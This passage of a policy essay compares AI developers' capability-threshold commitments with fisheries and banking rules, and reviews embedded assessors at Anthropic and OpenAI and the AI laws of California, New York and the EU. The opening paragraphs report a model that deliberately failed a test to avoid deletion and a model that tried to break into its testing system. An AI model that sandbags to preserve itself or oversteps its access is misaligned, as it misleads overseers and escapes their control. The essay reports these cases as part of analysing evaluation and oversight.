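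A model could also hide an ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. Goodhart's law usually concerns officials who manipulate an indicator, but a model that hides an ability could make the test result wrong even if the developer is honest.

Tests can also overstate ability, because models cheat. AISI reports that a setup error made one cyber test impossible, and the model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system. Such cheating could produce a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure.

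Karnofsky thinks developers can manage much of this by having skilled researchers try to get the best performance out of a model, and by acting when tests suggest that a threshold is near instead of waiting for proof. He also expects commitments to improve the tests, because test designers will know what to look for. Cotra (2026) is more doubtful, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" developers is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

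Fisheries scientists can't see the whole stock either, and they still write workable rules by leaving a margin for error and testing the rules in simulations. AI researchers can do something similar by training a model to hide a known ability and checking whether their tests reveal it. But success shows only that the tests can detect the kind of hiding that researchers thought of.

Even an accurate test can come too late. AISI finds that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every few months, and that the pace has quickened. If the doubling time is four months, the earlier lag formula gives

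growth during a six-month delay = 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

A developer that needs six months to test a model and prepare safeguards should then set its threshold at about a third of the level it considers dangerous. If the doubling time falls to two months, task length grows eightfold in those six months and the margin is far too small. Task length is only a rough guide, though, because a model that can work for twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

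### Outside assessors

Developers still make their own determinations, but in late 2026 two of them let outsiders examine more of the evidence. Under its earlier terms, Anthropic could veto the reviews it invited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under those terms, although Anthropic removed nothing from it.

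On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

Three weeks later, METR published a detailed report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which ones depended on the removed evidence.

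METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after that date, which was long enough for capabilities to nearly double at the illustrative rate.

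METR raised q, the term in the compliance condition for the chance that outsiders discover a doubtful determination. But it couldn't make Anthropic act on the finding. Williams and Freund explain that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, even declaring that the AI research threshold had been crossed committed the company only to pursuing the relevant goals on its safety roadmap.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different tasks:

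- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are studying whether models try to undermine the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.
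- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The publication terms are mixed. Apollo Research says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

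OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms did not meet Altman's promise.

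The table compares the two arrangements using the four kinds of independence from the drought example.

| Independence of | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Broad access to internal information, most of which Anthropic produces | Selected models and records, and OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more |
| Judgement | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions |
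| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the assessors and must approve Transluce's staff |
| Power to act | None | None |

Money is less of a problem than it might seem. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it. But an assessor that wants to keep its access may hesitate to offend the developer that grants it.

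Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. He adds that METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. METR's public disagreement over the threshold is some evidence that it can judge independently, but it does lack authority. Even bank supervisors, who can order changes, often waited too long to do so, so access probably helps most when a bad finding also creates a duty to act.

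Embedded assessors do have one advantage over earlier outside testers, in that they work inside the company and can detect problems sooner. Earlier testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

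### What a pause costs

A domestic law can require every weak bank to close, so no bank loses business to a rival that ignores the rule. A developer that pauses alone has no such protection. It resembles a country that cuts its mackerel catch while its neighbours keep fishing, and its position may be worse. A boat that stays in port for a year can catch as much as before when it returns, provided the stock holds up, but a developer that stops for four months may find its rivals a doubling ahead. Each extra month of work on safeguards puts it further behind.

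Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they think Anthropic could still promise more without waiting for others. It could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before deploying models above a stated capability. They also argue that a company that sees regulation as the only solution should campaign harder for it. Companies seem able to accept short delays, since both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety, but a pause of many months would be harder to accept.

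The southern bluefin tuna fishery, where a few governments had fixed shares of the catch and detected a large breach, suggests how to reduce what a developer loses by pausing. The leading AI developers are also few, but they have no agreed shares and can't easily see what their rivals are training. Amodei proposed embedded assessors partly to let companies verify one another's promises to slow down. Reliable verification could assure a developer that its rivals were pausing too, so it would lose less by pausing, but only if every serious rival, including those abroad, admitted assessors.

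### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most computationally demanding models. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and what safeguards it applies. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

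But SB 53 lets the developer choose the thresholds and change them. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could therefore loosen a threshold just before a model crosses it, and the law would require only an honest explanation.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could not have rewritten that ban themselves, but later amendments removed it.

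The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code define their own risk tiers and may revise them, but they must give the Commission's AI Office their reasons. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The Commission can find that this judgment falls short of the Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

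The size of the penalty matters when a pause is expensive. If pausing costs a developer $1 billion, California's $1 million fine is only 0.1% of that cost. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to change the decision if the developer expected to pay it.

There has been little time for enforcement, but an early dispute shows one difficulty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model rated High for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The outcome depends on how to read a phrase, as it did with the word "possess" in the Pressler Amendment, but here the developer wrote the phrase.

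Developers can also choose which document the law applies to. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework to meet its statutory duties, so its more ambitious promises can stay in a policy outside that framework. Unlike the law behind Germany's emergency brake, SB 53 neither fixes the threshold nor takes the decision away from those who must act.

### Where the comparison breaks down

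AI changes much faster than the other fields. Canadian scientists took four years to reconsider and replace the cod threshold, while Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has already outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk.

Defaults may suit such a field better than fixed thresholds. As with the time limits on nuclear plants, a rule could let a developer continue a large training run only while its latest safety tests were less than three months old. If new tests were late, the developer would have to stop the run, even if nobody had proved that the model had crossed a threshold.

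Some of the possible harm is also irreversible. Overfished stocks can recover and governments can repay debt, but a developer can't recall a stolen model, and nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered pandemic. Halac and Yared's case for tolerating an occasional breach fails if a single breach could be catastrophic.

Very large losses also justify acting on very small risks. Under the forecasters' rule, a $1 billion pause that would prevent a $1 trillion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.1 percent. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 alarms could be false, and people might stop heeding them long before the real one. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even over a few months, so a threshold this low may be impossible to apply.

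Finally, AI capability triggers have had almost no repeated trials, whereas hundreds of bank failures let researchers measure how supervisors behave. If a developer kept its promise in all of three hard tests, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95 percent level, with breaking it up to 63 percent of the time. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from a developer's record before the stakes become high.

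### A prototype for regulation

Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments doesn't depend on companies always keeping them. He argued in 2024 that voluntary commitments could be prototypes that let developers work out practical tests and safeguards, which regulators could later enforce. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive could still agree on how to respond, because those who expect them soon would get safeguards soon, and those who don't would expect little more than some testing. Developers could also use the commitments to plan ahead and hire the staff they need.

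The German brake supports this view, because legislators turned a failed promise into law. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Sceptics can reply that a promise doesn't bind a developer that can rewrite it, however useful the promise is as a draft. American legislators mostly adopted the least demanding part of the frameworks, the duty to publish and explain, and left out any firm duty to pause. Legal liability may even weaken the promises, because a company that can be sued over its framework has a reason to promise less, as a state does when it chooses which treaties to sign.

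The next round of laws should help show who is right. If the prototypes are working, legislators will take thresholds and safeguards that developers have already tried and make them mandatory for all developers. If the sceptics are right, developers will keep the thresholds in their legal frameworks vague, and the laws will still let them set those thresholds themselves.
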